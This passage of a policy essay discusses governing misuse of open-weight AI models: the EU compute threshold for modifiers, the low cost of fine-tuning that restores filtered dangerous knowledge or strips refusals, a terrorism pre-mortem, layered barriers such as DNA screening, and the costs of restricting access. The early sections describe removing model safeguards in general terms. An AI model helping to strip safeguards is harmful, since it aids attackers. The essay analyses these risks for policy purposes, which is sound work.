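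Someone who modifies a model can become its provider in law, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as the test. If C is the computing used to train the original model and M is the computing used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

M > C / 3

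Cheap fine-tuning falls far below this line. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 300 million words and word fragments, and the original training had used about 550 billion. For a given model, computing grows in proportion to the amount of text, so

M / C ≈ 300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

That is about 600 times too little to count. Removing refusals usually takes even less. Even the budget of roughly $1 million that Wallace and colleagues imagined for a serious attacker is only 2% of the $50 million of computing that went into GPT-4.

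The computing threshold makes sense for its main purpose, which is to avoid burdening a hospital or law firm that adapts a model to its own work. A criminal would ignore the duties anyway. The gap matters for people in between, such as a hobbyist or small company that openly publishes a model with its safeguards removed. They might obey a rule if it applied to them, and their uploads put these models within reach of people with no skill. A test based on how the change affects the safeguards, instead of how much computing it takes, would cover them. It would also cover people who weaken refusals by accident, so it would need an exemption or a light penalty for honest mistakes.

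### How mistakes combine

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, applies this exercise to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It traces how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with two imagined scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

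Stephen Casper, one of its authors, told Pazzanese that a major event here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same figures. An attack could meet this threshold and still be far smaller than the catastrophes in AI safety cases. Casper expects the harm to be biological, chemical or cyber, and the model to be open-weight or hosted with poor safeguards. If the first such attack involved a hosted model with strong safeguards, that would count against his expectation about the model.

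A hypothetical example shows why mistakes by several parties matter. Suppose three barriers stand between an attacker and a biological weapon: the model's refusals, the site or company that supplies the model, and the company that makes the DNA. Each barrier stops nine in ten attempts, and for simplicity we assume that they fail independently.

| What has gone wrong | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
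| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| The developer publishes weights whose refusals come off easily | 1 in 100 |
| A website also offers the stripped copy to everyone | 1 in 10 |
| The government also lets DNA firms skip screening | All of them |

Each mistake multiplies the number of successful attempts by ten. Each party can also excuse its own mistake by pointing to the others' barriers. The developer relies on screening, and the DNA firm assumes that chatbots refuse such requests. This is reasonable if both do their jobs, so somebody has to check that they do.

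The pre-mortem's focus may leave out the most likely kind of attack, conventional terrorism. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat it as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to hire experts in it. An attack with guns or home-made bombs could kill more than 50 people but not tens of thousands, so the pre-mortem's emphasis is right for the worst outcomes.

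### What would these measures cost?

Restricting access to a model leaves more power with whoever controls that access. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) presents this as a choice between control and distribution, where preventing one disaster may make another more likely. With Mythos Preview, for example, a private company chose which organisations could use the best available tool for finding their own weaknesses.

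Supporters of staged access reply that the limits are temporary and apply to only a few models. Opponents can answer that there is always a newer model, so people outside the chosen group stay permanently behind. This objection is strongest when a company picks the group privately. Publishing the criteria and giving access to any hospital or software project that meets them would address much of this objection, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to qualify.

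Identity checks and stored conversations intrude on the privacy of many innocent people to catch a few guilty ones. As dangerous abilities become cheaper to run, a government that relied on supervision would have to watch smaller and smaller companies, and eventually individuals. Those who favour early action warn that waiting could be worse for privacy. Breaking Defense expects a major attack to make compulsory data collection, surveillance and limits on distributing models more likely. Özcan and colleagues fear that a single serious misuse could end open release.

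That warning is plausible, but it could justify almost any measure, so each one needs its own justification. DNA screening is well justified because it examines orders for a specialised product that most people never buy. The case for making everyone identify themselves before downloading any model is weak, because the requirement would burden millions of people and someone who passed the check could still share the file.

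Withholding weights could harm research, because scientists need them to study how safeguards fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists such research among the main benefits of openness, and it suggests giving vetted researchers and auditors access to models that are too risky to publish. Critics of such arrangements worry that a company could turn away researchers who are likely to embarrass it, and that other scientists could not repeat the work.

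How much this matters depends on which danger a person fears most. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* treats AI takeover as the greatest concern and judges open release largely in that light. Someone with those priorities might accept more misuse in exchange for better safety research. However, much of that research doesn't need the newest models. O'Brien and colleagues learned a lot about data filtering from models with 6.9 billion weights. Withholding the newest models would do more harm to research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

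**Rules that bind only some countries.** Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there is no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. A European or American developer that holds back its weights may lose customers to a Chinese developer that releases them, and attackers can still use the Chinese model. Breaking Defense similarly argues that heavy-handed American rules could benefit China.

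Those who still favour rules can cite evidence that Chinese developers are paying attention to the problem. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and helped write the framework that recommends such delays. China's cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and list prohibited uses. Chinese and American experts both contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which holds that rivals often have a common interest in research on managing AI's risks. However, none of this obliges a company to hold back a model it would profit from releasing.

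The objection also applies more to some measures than to others. It is a serious problem for limits on release, because once weights are published in one country, people everywhere can get them. It also applies to DNA screening if an attacker can order from a country where firms don't screen. Repairing software depends less on foreign cooperation. A government that helps its hospitals install updates faster makes them harder to attack, whatever Moonshot or OpenAI releases next.
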